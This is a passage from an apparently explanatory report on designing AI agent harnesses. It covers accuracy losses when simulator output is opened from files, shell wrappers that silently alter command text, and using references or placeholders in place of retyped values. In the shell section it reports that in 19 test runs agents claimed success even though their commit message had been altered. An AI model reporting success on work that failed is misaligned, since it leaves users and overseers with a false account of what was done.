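### The accuracy cost of looking up files

A common compromise is to save long tool output as a file and let the agent open the parts it needs. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* that this can lower accuracy even when all the information is available. Their agents ran PHREEQC, a simulator of water chemistry, to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. The harness either pasted the simulator's report into the context or gave the agent a table of contents from which it could open sections.

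In one run with the table of contents, GPT-5.1 had to find the pH after a reaction. The report gave 2.751, which was one of the options, but the agent never opened the report. It read a second file, which it had told the simulator to create and which gave the pH as 2.75065. It then chose 2.750, truncating the value instead of rounding it. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42 to 60% of such runs.

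To rule out differences in the simulations, the team stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions, then continued each run three times with the report in its context and three times with the table of contents. It answered 71.2% correctly with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

The next table shows full GPT-5.2 runs under several arrangements. The third column covers only runs where the question was numerical and the agent saw the correct value.

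| What the harness provided | Report never seen (%) | Correct after seeing the value (%) | All answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in the context | 0.0 | 95.3 | 67.7 |
| Table of contents | 57.0 | 83.5 | 63.3 |
| Table of contents, told how to round | 55.1 | 81.5 | 59.5 |
| Table of contents, told to trust the report | 0.0 | 98.8 | 66.8 |
| Report in the context if short enough | 5.3 | 94.9 | 67.9 |

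Telling the model which file to use helped, but telling it to round properly didn't. When a pipeline keeps several versions of a record, such as a database response and an agent's own summary table, agents should likewise be told which one is authoritative.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable overall loss with the table of contents. The wrong options typically differed from the right one only in the last digit, so the test penalised small truncations that would be harmless in many other settings. Zhang and colleagues cite mixed results from other studies, including one in which delivering search results as files lowered accuracy for nine of ten combinations of harness and model.

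### Shells and wrappers that change a value

Even a correctly written value can change before it reaches a program. Many agents run programs through a shell, which reads commands as text and treats characters such as quotation marks and backslashes as special. The harness usually wraps the agent's command in more text or code, which may process those characters again.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* measured the effect in 47,828 recorded shell calls from developers using Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. One fault turned pairs of backslashes into single ones, and in 80.7% of those cases the wrong command ran without an error. In a separate test, 13 models had to save a program change with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote the command correctly, but the launch method altered it, and only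 one of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent still reported success.

The problem depends on how the harness starts the shell. On Linux, four harnesses that passed each command to the shell as a single argument delivered all 1,779 test calls unchanged. MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through MCP, can also introduce errors. One server that fetches web pages changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash and reported success.

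A reference such as `result_1` has no characters that a shell would misinterpret. But if the harness replaces it with a customer's name and pastes that name into a shell command, any quotation marks in the name could be lost. The study's repair tool, INTACT, avoids this by delivering the command through a route the wrapper doesn't interpret, such as a file, and it refuses commands it can't deliver unchanged. It recovered 79.2% of the test failures that involved a changed call. Stored records can be passed the same way, in a file or through the program's standard input.

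### When the model still has to write the value

A model can often avoid retyping values, even in tasks that seem to require it. To sort a ledger into categories, it can return only entry numbers and categories and let code move the entries. To tell a customer when an order will arrive, it can write "Your order will arrive on {deliver_by}" and let code insert the date. Anthropic describes a similar technique for privacy, in which the harness shows the model placeholders such as `[EMAIL_1]` and restores the real addresses when the model passes the placeholders to another tool. If a carrier can't access the wholesaler's storage, code can still write the outgoing message from the saved record.

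Passing references can't fully protect translations and summaries, because the model has to produce new text. Placeholders can protect the names and amounts in a translation, but the model could still mistranslate whether a payment is due or already made. A summary also requires the model to decide what to leave out, which code can't do by copying.

The model also has to write a value when no field contains it yet. If a customer emails to ask for delivery on "3 February 2027", the model can mark the phrase and let code copy it. If the customer writes "the first Wednesday in February", the model, or a date tool it calls, has to work out 2027-02-03. Someone should check that date against the email once. The harness can then store it, and later agents need only the reference.
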